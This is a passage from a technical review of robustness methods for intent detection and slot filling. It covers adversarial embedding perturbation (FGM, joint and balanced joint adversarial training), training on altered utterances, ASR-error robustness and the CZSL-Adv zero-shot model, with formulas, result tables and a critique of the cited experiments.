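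Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues asked 14 volunteers whether the original labels were still reasonable for 120 altered utterances. The volunteers accepted about 94% of the slot labels, close to the 94% to 97% they accepted for unaltered utterances. They accepted only 86% to 89% of the intent labels, compared with nearly 98% for unaltered utterances. The Random set lowered intent accuracy by 4.2 points on average, less than the roughly ten-point drop in acceptance of the intent labels, so the intent loss may not reflect any real failure. Slot F1 fell by 7.5 points while the slot labels stayed almost as acceptable as before, so most of that loss is probably genuine.

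Einolghozati and colleagues checked their paraphrases most thoroughly. They had two annotators label every selected paraphrase and a third settle disagreements, and they removed meaningless or ambiguous sentences. The model's whole-sentence accuracy was 87.1% on the clean test set and averaged 29.2% on the adversarial ones. The researchers had kept only paraphrases that changed the predicted intent, so the second figure does not measure accuracy on paraphrases in general.

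The model gave every sentence in these sets a different intent from its original, and annotators fully agreed with its new answer in 29% of them, which is a useful estimate of how often such a change is justified. Einolghozati and colleagues noted that the paraphrase rarely corrected an earlier mistake, so in most of these cases it must have changed the right answer. An automatic test without new labels would have counted all of these cases as errors.

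In a larger check of LAUG's labels, annotators examined 1,000 altered MultiWOZ utterances of each type and judged 96.7% to 99.2% of the labels correct. Even if every wrong label counted as a model error, this would explain only a small part of the 11-point loss on simulated speech. Sengupta and colleagues had specialists inspect a quarter of each noisy set that their staff wrote, and required at least 95% of the sample to be realistic and representative of its noise type. That standard does not directly test whether the intent label still holds. Swapping "flight" for "plane", for example, often preserves the meaning in everyday speech, but ATIS has separate intents for flights and aircraft, so a few of the counted errors may be defensible answers.

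The objection that edits may change an utterance's meaning applies most strongly to search attacks, because a search for changed predictions will also find such edits. Dirkson and colleagues relied on automatic limits to prevent this. They raised the minimum similarity for synonyms from the 0 used in earlier work to 0.5, which excluded pairs such as "bought" and "forfeited", and they did not alter the entity.

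### Training on altered utterances

All of these groups except Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues and Dirkson and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of adding altered utterances to the training data. Sengupta and colleagues found that training on one kind of noise often protects against another. Training with synonyms raised intent accuracy on ATIS paraphrases from 77.8 to 91.0, almost as much as training with paraphrases did. Capitals were the exception, because training on capitalised text brought slot F1 on capitalised ATIS requests up to 94.9, while the best of the other noise types reached only 50.1. A model trained on a mixture of all types gained an average of 10.8 points of intent accuracy and 15 of slot F1, but lost about one point of slot F1 on clean SNIPS text and none on clean ATIS text.

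For Einolghozati and colleagues, back-translated training data raised average accuracy on the adversarial sets from 29.2% to 40.3%. They also tried adversarial logit pairing, which penalises a model for scoring a sentence and its paraphrase differently. For $P$ pairs it adds the term

$$\frac{\lambda}{P} \sum \Big( L(I, \tilde{I}) + \sum_s L(S_s, \tilde{S}_s) \Big)$$

to the loss, where $I$ and $S_s$ are the model's raw scores for the intent and for slot $s$, the tilde marks the paraphrase, $L$ is the mean squared difference and $\lambda$ sets the weight. Combining both methods gave 41.3%, one point more than the extra data alone, but accuracy on clean text fell from 87.1% to 83.6%. Sengupta and colleagues likewise saw no overall benefit from adding logit pairing to their mixture. Peng and colleagues reported F1 gains of up to about 30% from a simple form of data augmentation in Chinese.

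In LAUG's experiments, training on altered utterances helped much more when the test noise came from the same generator as the training noise. For the BERT model, the recovery rate (the share of lost F1 that this training restored) was 91% on simulated disfluencies and 68% on simulated speech recognition. When Liu, Takanobu and colleagues left the simulated speech out of the training mixture, the score on that test fell from 89.9 to 83.5, close to the 82.4 of a model trained without altered data. On recordings of real speakers, the full mixture raised F1 from 65.2 to 69.1, a recovery rate of 14%.

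## Training on perturbed word embeddings

To add altered utterances to the training data, someone must write or generate them and work out their labels. Gradient perturbation avoids both tasks by leaving the words and labels alone and slightly changing the word embeddings, with a new change for every example at every training step. He et al. use it in a zero-shot model, but most experiments on gradient perturbation train and test on the same domains, so they measure resistance to altered or unfamiliar wording, not transfer to new domains.

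### From the worst case to one gradient step

Let $s$ be the embeddings of a whole utterance joined into one long vector, $y$ the correct labels and $L(s, y)$ the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct labels a low probability. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to reduce $L(s, y)$. Adversarial training also reduces the loss at the worst point close to $s$, which means first solving

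$$\max_{\|\eta\| \le \epsilon} L(s + \eta, y),$$

where $\eta$ is the perturbation and $\epsilon$ is the radius of the ball in which it must lie. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large neural network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, therefore treated the loss as a straight line near the input:

$$L(s + \eta, y) \approx L(s, y) + g \cdot \eta, \qquad g = \nabla_s L(s, y).$$

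Only the product $g \cdot \eta$ depends on the perturbation. It equals $\|g\|\,\|\eta\| \cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two vectors, so it is largest when $\eta$ points in the direction of $g$ and has the full length $\epsilon$:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|}.$$

Papers on slot filling call this the fast gradient method (FGM) or fast gradient value (FGV). Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, with $g = (3, 4)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The gradient has length 5, so $\eta = (0.06, 0.08)$, and the loss should rise by about $3 \times 0.06 + 4 \times 0.08 = 0.5$. A perturbation of the same length at right angles to the gradient, such as $(-0.08, 0.06)$, should leave the loss unchanged.

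Goodfellow and colleagues worked with images and limited the change to each pixel separately. Their formula, $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, would give $(0.1, 0.1)$ in this example. The version that limits the total length of the change comes from *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016), which first applied the idea to word embeddings.

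For models that label every word, *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2018) defines the perturbation of word $t$ as $\epsilon g^{(t)} / \|g\|$, where $g^{(t)}$ is that word's gradient and $\|g\|$ is the length of all the words' gradients joined together. This means $\epsilon$ sets the total size of the perturbation across all the words, and the words to which the loss is most sensitive move the most. If one word has the gradient $(3, 4)$ and another $(0, 12)$, the joint length is 13, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the first word moves by about 0.04 and the second by about 0.09.

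Training with random noise of the same size is much less effective, because a random vector in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to the gradient. For a ten-word request with 64 numbers per word, the cosine of the angle is typically about 0.04, so random noise changes the loss by only about 4% as much as the gradient perturbation does. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on images of handwritten digits, adversarial training cut the error rate on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%, while two networks trained with random noise still misclassified 86% and 90% of them.

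### Perturbed embeddings and real words

A model could make a perturbation of fixed length harmless by scaling up its embeddings, without becoming more robust. If it multiplied its embeddings by 100 and divided the next layer's weights by 100, its predictions would stay the same, but the perturbation would have a hundredth of its former effect. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by normalising the embeddings so that each dimension has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the vocabulary, weighted by word frequency.

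A small change to a word embedding usually produces a vector that matches no word in the vocabulary, whereas a small change to an image's pixels still produces an image. Miyato and colleagues therefore proposed their method only as a regulariser, to reduce overfitting, and not as a defence against an attacker. Sato and colleagues brought the perturbation closer to real text by building it only from directions that lead from a word to its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. People can then read the perturbation as a proposed word replacement, though the perturbed vector still may not match a word.

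Real edits often fall outside the $\epsilon$-ball. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *SemRoDe* that replacing a word usually moves its embedding by more than $\epsilon$, into a region that training never covered. When BERT splits a misspelled word into fragments, the utterance also gains vectors. Perturbing the original vectors cannot reproduce this change.

Tests on other language tasks suggest that the method helps more on clean text than against attacks. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using up to three small gradient steps for each perturbation. Accuracy on short clean reviews rose from 85.3% to 86.6%. Across four word-replacement attacks, the average success rate barely changed on short reviews (from 62.0% to 60.5%)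 and rose slightly on long ones (from 63.8% to 66.2%). Results varied widely between attacks. On short reviews, the success rate of one attack, which swaps in close synonyms, fell from 34% to 21%, while another's rose from 82% to 88%. The method was much faster than training on searched word replacements, however. It roughly doubled the ordinary training time on long reviews, while training on searched replacements took about twenty times as long as ordinary training.

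More recent results are somewhat more favourable. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained search and reward models on a one-step perturbation and attacked them with a search over character and word edits. The attack needed an average of 80 edits, instead of 63, to push an irrelevant passage to the top of the results. Training directly on such edits raised the number to 161. The perturbation also reduced the loss on clean text for all three kinds of model they tested.

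### Joint adversarial training for intents and slots

Cao and colleagues applied gradient perturbation to joint intent detection and slot filling. Unlike Miyato and colleagues, they intended it to protect against noisy requests. They used two small models and several versions of BERT. In both small models, one LSTM reads word and character embeddings, and a second LSTM with a conditional random field predicts the slot tags. The two differ only in how they summarise the utterance for the intent classifier. One uses attention, a learned weighted average of the word vectors, and the other uses max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each dimension.

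The joint loss is the sum of the intent loss and the slot loss, $L_J = L_I + L_S$. Joint adversarial training (JAT) computes a single perturbation from the gradient of this sum, adds it to the normalised embeddings, and trains the model on the clean and perturbed versions together:

$$L_{JAT} = L_J(s, y) + L_J(s + \eta, y), \qquad \eta = \epsilon \, \frac{\nabla_s L_J}{\|\nabla_s L_J\|}.$$

One perturbation rarely affects both tasks equally. The slot loss covers a whole sequence of tags and the intent loss only one label, and Cao and colleagues found that the two losses sometimes differ by an order of magnitude. The larger gradient then mostly determines the perturbation's direction. For example, if the intent loss has the gradient $(1, 0)$ and the slot loss has $(0, 5)$, their sum is $(1, 5)$, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the perturbation is about $(0.02, 0.098)$. This raises the intent loss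 by about 0.02 and the slot loss by about 0.49, so the model is trained against much stronger attacks on slot filling than on intent detection.

Balanced joint adversarial training (BJAT) adds a penalty, the balance factor, for unequal effects:

$$\alpha = \left| \frac{L_I^{adv} - L_I}{L_I + \beta} - \frac{L_S^{adv} - L_S}{L_S + \beta} \right|, \qquad L_{BJAT} = L_{JAT} + \alpha.$$

The superscript "adv" marks the loss on the perturbed embeddings, and $\beta$ is a constant ($10^{-8}$) that prevents division by zero. If the clean losses in the example are 0.1 for the intent and 1 for the slots, the perturbation raises them by 20% and 49%, and $\alpha$ is about 0.29. The factor measures only the difference between these proportional increases, so it would be zero if both losses doubled. The adversarial loss still trains the model to resist the perturbation. In the experiments, the gap between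 adversarial and clean loss kept fluctuating after 40 passes over the data with JAT, but changed smoothly with BJAT.

Cao and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.08 for the small models and 0.008 for BERT. In BERT they perturbed the output of the final layer instead of the word embeddings, so the BERT results come from a slightly different method.

### Results on clean text

| Model | ATIS intent accuracy | ATIS slot F1 | ATIS whole-sentence accuracy | SNIPS intent accuracy | SNIPS slot F1 | SNIPS whole-sentence accuracy |
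|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 95.1 | 93.9 | 80.5 | 96.6 | 89.7 | 75.8 |
| Attention + JAT | 95.6 | 94.6 | 82.9 | 96.3 | 91.7 | 80.1 |
| Attention + BJAT | 96.7 | 95.3 | 84.6 | 97.5 | 93.7 | 84.1 |
| Max-pooling | 95.5 | 93.4 | 79.6 | 97.1 | 90.2 | 77.7 |
| Max-pooling + JAT | 96.0 | 94.7 | 83.0 | 97.4 | 92.1 | 81.2 |
| Max-pooling + BJAT | 96.5 | 95.1 | 84.2 | 97.7 | 93.1 | 83.3 |
| BERT-base | 97.9 | 96.0 | 88.6 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 92.6 |
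| BERT-base + BJAT | 98.1 | 96.0 | 88.7 | 99.1 | 96.9 | 93.0 |

BJAT improved the small models considerably, raising the attention model's slot F1 on SNIPS by 4.0 points and its whole-sentence accuracy by 8.3 points. Cao and colleagues report the accuracy gain as 10.9%, which is relative to the original accuracy of 75.8%. The balance factor accounts for about half of each gain.

BERT gained very little. Its whole-sentence accuracy rose by 0.4 points on SNIPS, or about three of the 700 test requests, and by 0.1 points on ATIS, or one request out of 893. Chen and colleagues had reported a slot F1 of 97.0 on SNIPS for the same kind of model, slightly above BJAT's 96.9. The small models probably had more overfitting for a regulariser to correct, because they started from random embeddings and learned only from the training requests.

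### Three misspelling tests

Cao and colleagues then misspelled words in the test requests by adding, changing or deleting characters. They misspelled one randomly chosen slot word per request in the first test, one context word (a word outside the slots) in the second, and one of each in the third. The table gives slot F1, and its last column gives the average drop over the three tests as a percentage of each model's clean score.

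| Data set | Model | Clean | Slot word | Context word | Both | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | Attention | 93.9 | 82.9 | 83.4 | 77.2 | 13.56% |
| | Attention + JAT | 94.6 | 88.3 | 84.9 | 75.8 | 12.26% |
| | Attention + BJAT | 95.3 | 93.5 | 85.1 | 77.1 | 10.57% |
| | Max-pooling | 93.4 | 83.3 | 82.3 | 72.5 | 15.02% |
| | Max-pooling + BJAT | 95.1 | 92.7 | 86.1 | 80.5 | 9.12% |
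| | BERT | 96.0 | 81.9 | 79.0 | 67.3 | 20.8% |
| | BERT + BJAT | 96.0 | 82.6 | 80.8 | 70.1 | 18.9% |
| SNIPS | Attention | 89.7 | 77.6 | 72.1 | 62.5 | 21.15% |
| | Attention + JAT | 91.7 | 78.4 | 74.3 | 63.3 | 21.48% |
| | Attention + BJAT | 93.7 | 84.7 | 78.3 | 67.9 | 17.85% |
| | Max-pooling | 90.2 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 62.8 | 22.48% |
| | Max-pooling + BJAT | 93.1 | 83.4 | 78.7 | 66.7 | 18.08% |
| | BERT | 96.7 | 90.8 | 80.6 | 72.8 | 15.8% |
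| | BERT + BJAT | 96.9 | 91.7 | 81.2 | 73.1 | 15.2% |

BJAT reduced the average loss in every case, but most of the loss remained. On SNIPS, it raised the attention model's average score on misspelled text by 6.2 points, from 70.7 to 77.0. Its score on clean text rose by 4.0 points, so about two thirds of the improvement reflects a better model in general and the rest reflects greater resistance to typos. JAT without the balance factor did not help this model resist typos on SNIPS, because the model's relative loss rose slightly, from 21.15% to 21.48%.

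The BERT results on ATIS are easier to interpret because the clean slot F1 stayed at 96.0. Misspellings lowered the ordinary model's score by an average of 19.9 points, and BJAT recovered 1.8 of those points, or about 9%. On SNIPS, BERT's average score on misspelled text rose by only 0.6 points.

With two misspelled words per ATIS request, BJAT raised the max-pooling model's score by eight points but did not improve the attention model's, which was 77.2 without BJAT and 77.1 with it. The two models have the same slot tagger and differ only in the intent classifier, so it is hard to see why BJAT should help one so much more. Cao and colleagues give only one score per setting, so some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

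On SNIPS, every model lost more slot F1 from a misspelled context word than from a misspelled slot word. This fits the evidence from fillers and natural noise that slot taggers depend heavily on surrounding words. The misspellings affected intent accuracy much less, as in most other tests. BERT's average relative loss fell from 3.16% to 2.55% on ATIS and from 2.13% to 1.62% on SNIPS.

These misspellings are all random, so the scores measure how well BJAT handles ordinary typos and give little indication of how well it would withstand an adversarial attack.

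### Unseen words and rare intents

The same models also did better on words that never occurred in the training data. The slot types of these words did occur there, so a model tagging an unfamiliar artist's name has already learned the slot type "artist" from other examples. On SNIPS, BJAT raised tagging accuracy on unseen words from 77.2% to 84.8% for the attention model and to 88.6% for the max-pooling model. On ATIS, the attention model improved from 31.4% to 51.0%, though the published percentages are consistent with only 51 such words in the test set.

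Accuracy also improved on rare intents. The attention model already recognised 98.6% of the flight requests that dominate ATIS, and its accuracy on the remaining intents rose from 87.9% to 93.2%.

### Perturbing only open-vocabulary slots

New words are most common in slots that can take almost any value, such as the names of albums, books and playlists. The words in a title can also mislead a model about the rest of the request. In "a day no pigs would die deserves a best rating of 6", the book title contains a verb phrase, "would die", which an ordinary tagger left out of the slot.

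Yan, He and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Decoupling for Recognizing Open-Vocabulary Slots*, used gradient perturbation to make models rely less on the words inside such a slot and more on the rest of the sentence. Their method has three steps. The model first computes the ordinary loss $L$ for a training request. It then computes the gradient for every word, scales it to length $\epsilon$, and multiplies it by a mask that is 1 for words in open-vocabulary slots and 0 for all others. Finally, the model reads the request again with the masked perturbation added and computes a second loss, $L'$. Training minimises

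$$\lambda L + (1 - \lambda) L',$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$. In the example, the perturbation would shift the six words of the title and leave "deserves a best rating of 6" intact, so the context would be the more reliable evidence for the slot. The mask requires the correct labels, which are available during training. At test time the model reads the unperturbed request and needs no mask.

Yan and colleagues classified nine of the 39 SNIPS slot types as open-vocabulary because their values were long and varied, along with four of the eight types in a collection of restaurant requests. On SNIPS, a bidirectional LSTM produced these slot F1 scores:

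| Training | All slots | Open-vocabulary slots | Other slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 71.8 | 94.5 |
| Random noise on slot words | 92.5 | 82.4 | 95.5 |
| Adversarial semantic decoupling | 94.6 | 86.1 | 97.1 |

Perturbing the words of all slots gave 84.4 on the open-vocabulary types, which supports the more selective mask. The score was highest with a perturbation size of $\epsilon = 1.5$ and fell to 82.1 with $\epsilon = 3$, slightly below the score for random noise.

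With BERT, decoupling raised F1 on open-vocabulary slots from 79.8 to 88.1, but random noise raised it to 87.3. Most of BERT's improvement therefore did not require the gradient. Perturbing the embeddings of a title's words in any direction may be enough to make a strong model use the context.

Yan and colleagues tested only on unaltered requests, so their results show that the method helps models handle new slot values but don't show whether it helps them resist changed wording. The method might make some changes more harmful, because it makes a model rely more on context, and models that rely on context are already vulnerable to fillers and to typos outside the slots.

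### Adapting the idea to speech recognition errors

Speech recognition errors depend on how words sound, so a gradient perturbation need not resemble them. *Adversarial Knowledge Distillation For Robust Spoken Language Understanding* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless combined adversarial training with knowledge distillation to counter these errors. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large pre-trained "teacher". The teacher's probabilities carry more information than the correct label alone because they also indicate which wrong answers are nearly right. The combination is meant to give the student some of the teacher's accuracy and greater tolerance of recognition errors. Wang and colleagues reported significant improvements over competing methods on existing data sets and on a classification set built from a real spoken dialogue system.

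A more direct approach replaces the artificial perturbation with the recogniser's actual output. Ruan, Nechaev and colleagues, in *Towards an ASR error robust Spoken Language Understanding System*, started from virtual adversarial training, a variant by Miyato and colleagues that needs no labels. It penalises a model for giving different output probabilities to an input and its perturbed version. For intent detection, Ruan and colleagues compared the correct transcript $X$ with the recognised text $A$ of the same recording:

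$$L = a\,\mathrm{CE}(y; X) + b\,\mathrm{CE}(y; A) + c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid A),\, p(y \mid X)\big).$$

CE is the ordinary classification loss, KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are weights. To guard against overfitting to errors, Ruan and colleagues count a model as more robust only if it improves on recognised text without getting worse on correct transcripts.

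On a few million requests from Amazon's Alexa, the best setting was $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = 40$. It improved intent F1 by 4.4% on recognised text and 0.9% on transcripts, relative to the ordinary model. Simply adding the recognised text to the training data improved intent F1 by 1.8% on recognised text and left it unchanged on transcripts. Training on recognised text alone made intent F1 on transcripts 3.8% worse. On the public ATIS recordings, intent F1 on recognised text rose from 96.2 to 96.5. There was less room for improvement because the recogniser got only about 4% of words wrong.

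Slots required a different method because the transcript's tags may not fit the recognised text. Ruan and colleagues copied a slot label only when the slot's whole value appeared unchanged in the recognised text. They left the words of damaged slots unlabelled, and changed the conditional random field to add up the probabilities of all possible tags for those words instead of treating one tag as correct. Slot F1 on recognised ATIS text rose from 94.8 to 95.0, and the relative gains on Alexa requests ranged from 0.9% for music to 10.7% for notifications. These scores measure whether a model can still find a correctly transcribed slot near an error. They exclude slots whose values the recogniser transcribed incorrectly, so they don't measure whether a model can recover those values.

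## Contrastive zero-shot slot filling with adversarial training

CZSL-Adv (contrastive zero-shot learning with adversarial attack), a model by He and colleagues, combines gradient perturbation with zero-shot slot filling. It keeps the two steps of Coach, which first finds the words that form a slot and then assigns each span a type. It adds a contrastive loss to the first step and gradient noise to the second. Both are used only during training, so at test time CZSL-Adv labels a request in much the same way as Coach.

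### The contrastive loss

The first step tags spans with the same kind of network as Coach. The contrastive loss replaces Coach's template regularization and uses the same kind of templates. For the Portsmouth request, the correct template is "play track by artist on service", and two wrong ones are "play city by album on object name" and "play year by object name on playlist".

A second LSTM with an attention layer turns each template into a single vector. Let $u_k$ be the vector of the $k$-th request in a batch of $N$, $u_k^p$ the vector of its correct template and $u_{k,i}^n$ the vector of the $i$-th of its $M$ wrong templates. The loss is

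$$L_{con} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \max\big(0,\; s + d(u_k, u_k^p) - d(u_k, u_{k,i}^n)\big),$$

where $d$ is the ordinary straight-line distance and $s$ is the margin. He and colleagues used a margin of 0.15, two wrong templates per request and batches of 32 requests.

Suppose the Portsmouth request is 0.40 from its correct template, 0.50 from the first wrong one and 0.60 from the second. The first wrong template adds $0.15 + 0.40 - 0.50 = 0.05$ to the loss. It is already farther away than the correct template, but by less than the 0.15 margin, so training continues to separate them. For the second wrong template, the sum is $0.15 + 0.40 - 0.60 = -0.05$. The loss counts this as 0, so the pair doesn't affect the model until the distances change.

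Coach's template regularization has no such stopping point. Ignoring a constant factor, it would score the same two pairs as $0.40^2 - 0.50^2 = -0.09$ and $0.40^2 - 0.60^2 = -0.20$, and would keep pushing both wrong templates away. But the margin in the contrastive loss applies only to the difference between the distances, so distances of 2.40 and 2.60 would also give a loss of 0, even though the request would be far from its correct template.

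He and colleagues replace each slot word with probability 0.5 but do not specify what happens to the rest. If those slots keep their correct labels, a wrong template can differ from the correct one in a single slot, as in "play album by artist on service", where "album" should be "track". Such a template probably teaches the model more about the difference between a track and an album than one with every label wrong.

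The stated aim of the loss is to bring each slot value close to its description, but the formula compares whole requests, so it affects the word "portsmouth" only indirectly. For example, the encoder can bring the request closer to the correct template by representing "portsmouth", in this sentence, somewhat like the word "track". *Adaptive End-to-End Metric Learning for Zero-Shot Cross-Domain Slot Filling* classifies this approach as instance-level contrast and compares individual slots instead.

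The loss also only partly addresses He and colleagues' objection that Coach's first step ignores slot descriptions. Slot names now influence the encoder during training, but in a new domain the first step still takes only the request as input, so a better description of a new slot cannot help the model find that slot's values.

### Gradient noise in the second step

The second step averages the LSTM's vectors for the words in a span, whereas Coach uses another LSTM to combine them. It then matches the result to a slot description, as Coach does. The loss for this matching is $L_{slot}$.

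During training, the model uses the fast gradient method on $L_{slot}$ to perturb the input embeddings, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. It then processes the request again and obtains a second loss, $L'_{slot}$. Training then minimises

$$L_{adv} = L_{slot} + L'_{slot}.$$

The change to the input is tiny. Each word has an embedding of 400 numbers, so the eight-word Portsmouth request has 3,200. If the length limit applies to the whole request, each number typically changes by just under 0.002.

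The straight-line approximation behind the fast gradient method shows what this loss rewards. The noise raises the loss by about $\epsilon \|g\|$, where $\|g\|$ is the length of the gradient, so

$$L_{adv} \approx 2 L_{slot} + \epsilon \|g\|.$$

The last term is a penalty on steepness. It favours models whose choice of slot type changes little when the input moves slightly.

The gradient and the second loss concern only the choice of slot type. The noise therefore trains the model to classify a perturbed "portsmouth" as a track, but does not directly train it to find where a slot begins and ends in perturbed input. Span detection may still benefit indirectly, because the two steps share an encoder.

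### Scores with no target examples

He et al. used the standard zero-shot test on SNIPS, with 1,542 to 1,600 test utterances per domain. The table shows slot F1.

| Target domain | Coach | Coach with template regularization | Contrastive loss only | Gradient noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddToPlaylist | 45.23 | 50.90 | 53.29 | 52.51 | 53.89 |
| BookRestaurant | 33.45 | 34.01 | 37.97 | 33.24 | 34.06 |
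| GetWeather | 47.93 | 50.47 | 48.70 | 48.07 | 52.24 |
| PlayMusic | 28.89 | 32.01 | 29.14 | 34.92 | 34.59 |
| RateBook | 25.67 | 22.06 | 29.55 | 27.05 | 31.53 |
| SearchCreativeWork | 43.91 | 46.65 | 49.32 | 47.63 | 50.61 |
| FindScreeningEvent | 25.64 | 25.63 | 25.95 | 25.63 | 30.05 |
| Average | 35.82 | 37.39 | 39.13 | 38.44 | 40.99 |

CZSL-Adv scored 3.6 points higher on average than Coach with template regularization, the best earlier model in the comparison. Removing the contrastive loss lowered its average by 2.55 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.86.

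More than a third of the 3.6-point lead comes from RateBook, where CZSL-Adv was 9.5 points ahead. Template regularization lowered Coach's score in that domain, so the lead over plain Coach there is only 5.9 points. Over the other six domains, the average lead over Coach with template regularization is 2.6 points.

Whether the two additions reinforce each other depends on the baseline. Compared with Coach with template regularization, they add 1.7 and 1.1 points separately and 3.6 together, more than the sum. Compared with plain Coach, they add 3.3 and 2.6 points separately and 5.2 together, less than the sum. Plain Coach is arguably the fairer baseline for the contrastive loss, which replaces template regularization. The fairer baseline for the noise depends on whether the noise-only model kept template regularization, which is unclear from the paper.

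Neither baseline exactly isolates the effect of the two additions, because He and colleagues also changed how the model summarises a span. When Liu and colleagues replaced the span LSTM in Coach with a sum of the word vectors, its average F1 fell from 35.8 to 33.9. The new model uses averaging, which is closely related to summing, so without the two additions it might score below Coach, and their contribution could be larger than the table suggests. He and colleagues do not report a score for that version.

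There is a similar gap in the evidence for the noise. With $\epsilon = 0$, $L_{adv}$ would still equal twice $L_{slot}$. If training simply adds the losses, the second pass gives the choice of slot type more weight relative to span detection and the contrastive loss. Some of the improvement credited to the noise could come from this change in weighting. A run with the second pass but no noise would have separated the two effects.

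### Scores with 50 target examples

He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 labelled utterances from the target domain added to the training data.

| Target domain | Coach with template regularization | Contrastive loss only | Gradient noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddToPlaylist | 74.68 | 77.71 | 78.81 | 76.18 |
| BookRestaurant | 74.82 | 77.35 | 75.08 | 76.28 |
| GetWeather | 79.64 | 81.85 | 80.73 | 83.28 |
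| PlayMusic | 66.38 | 65.59 | 63.55 | 68.17 |
| RateBook | 84.62 | 84.31 | 86.74 | 87.22 |
| SearchCreativeWork | 64.56 | 66.41 | 64.59 | 66.49 |
| FindScreeningEvent | 83.85 | 81.14 | 82.46 | 83.26 |
| Average | 75.51 | 76.34 | 75.99 | 77.27 |

CZSL-Adv's lead over Coach with template regularization shrank from 3.6 points in the zero-shot test to 1.8 with 50 examples. He and colleagues took this as a sign that their method helps most when data are scarce. But the baseline also had less room for improvement with 50 examples. CZSL-Adv closed about 6% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score in the zero-shot test and about 7% with 50 examples, so the conclusion depends on the measure.

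The 50 utterances helped far more than the new training losses. They raised the average F1 of CZSL-Adv by 36 points, ten times its zero-shot lead over Coach. A developer with the 500 labelled utterances that He and colleagues used for tuning would probably get better results by training on some of them.

### Where the combination does not help

On BookRestaurant, the contrastive loss alone scored 37.97, and adding the noise lowered this to 34.06, almost the same as Coach with template regularization. He and colleagues did not explain the drop. BookRestaurant has the most slot types of any SNIPS domain, including several with similar names, such as "restaurant name" and "restaurant type". This makes choosing a type unusually hard, but it does not explain why adding noise lowered the score. On PlayMusic, the noise alone scored slightly higher than the combination (34.92 against 34.59), and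 the contrastive loss alone scored nearly three points below Coach with template regularization.

With 50 target examples, the combination was the best model in only three of the seven domains. Each of its two parts alone did better than the combination on AddToPlaylist, and the contrastive loss alone also did better on BookRestaurant. Coach with template regularization did better on FindScreeningEvent, and the older Robust Zero-shot Tagger did better on SearchCreativeWork, with a score of 67.81.

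The zero-shot results for GetWeather and FindScreeningEvent are puzzling in a different way. In both domains, neither addition alone improved on plain Coach by as much as one point, yet together they added more than four. Some interaction is plausible because a slot counts as correct only if both its span and its type are right, so gains in the two steps multiply. But multiplying the separate gains would give combined scores of about 49 on GetWeather and 26 on FindScreeningEvent, well below the actual 52 and 30.

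Chance differences between training runs are another possible explanation. He and colleagues marked the best zero-shot score in each domain as significantly better than the baselines ($p < 0.05$), but reported neither the number of runs nor the statistical test. Their Coach scores match those of Liu and colleagues to the second decimal, so they evidently copied those scores instead of retraining Coach. The average over seven domains is more trustworthy than the scores for individual domains, which are weak evidence about when each part helps.

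All the scores come from SNIPS, where requests in the same domain tend to follow similar patterns, which suits a loss built on templates. Liu and colleagues also tried template regularization on news text, training on general news and testing on science and technology news with the same four entity types. It raised F1 by only 0.5 points with no target examples and lowered it by 0.9 points with 50. They suggested that the wording of news is too open for templates to capture. The contrastive loss may have the same limitation.

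### The size of the noise

He et al. varied $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 2.5 in four domains: AddToPlaylist, BookRestaurant, GetWeather and FindScreeningEvent. The smallest value, 0.1, gave the best F1 in all four. With a large $\epsilon$, the linear approximation becomes unreliable, and the perturbed embeddings may differ too much from the original words for the labels to still apply.

The best setting could be lower than 0.1, since that was the lowest value in the comparison. On BookRestaurant, the model with no noise did better than the model with $\epsilon = 0.1$. Yan and colleagues found a much larger best value, 1.5, but they perturbed only the words inside open-vocabulary slots. Noise of the same length can also affect models differently, because its effect depends on the scale of the embeddings.

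A developer would have trouble choosing $\epsilon$ for a domain with no labels. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018) faced this problem with images in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, since nobody knows in advance how different a new domain will be. They trained several models with perturbations of different sizes and, for each test image, used the most confident model.

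### Transfer or resistance to attack

In their abstract, He and colleagues present the noise as a way to improve "model robustness". They give two reasons for using it: earlier models generalise poorly because labelled source-domain data are limited, and they are vulnerable to noisy requests. The experiments address only generalisation. The attack named in the title is used only during training, and every reported score is for ordinary SNIPS requests. He and colleagues did not test the model on typos, paraphrases, fillers or speech recognition errors, or on requests that an attacker had altered to make it fail.

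The results are therefore evidence of better transfer to new domains. A test of resistance to attacks would alter the requests in the held-out domain and compare how much F1 the model loses when trained with and without noise. Clean scores don't measure this loss, because a model with a higher clean score can still lose just as much when the wording changes.

Evidence from other tasks gives little reason to assume that resistance to attacks also improved. Miyato and colleagues, whom He and colleagues cite for the technique, offered it only as a regulariser, and Altinisik and colleagues found that training on altered text gave better protection. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) describes other work that trained language models with perturbed embeddings but paid little attention to actual attacks.

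The design of CZSL-Adv raises a more specific doubt because its noise does not directly train the model to locate slot boundaries. Fillers and punctuation often make a model misplace these boundaries.

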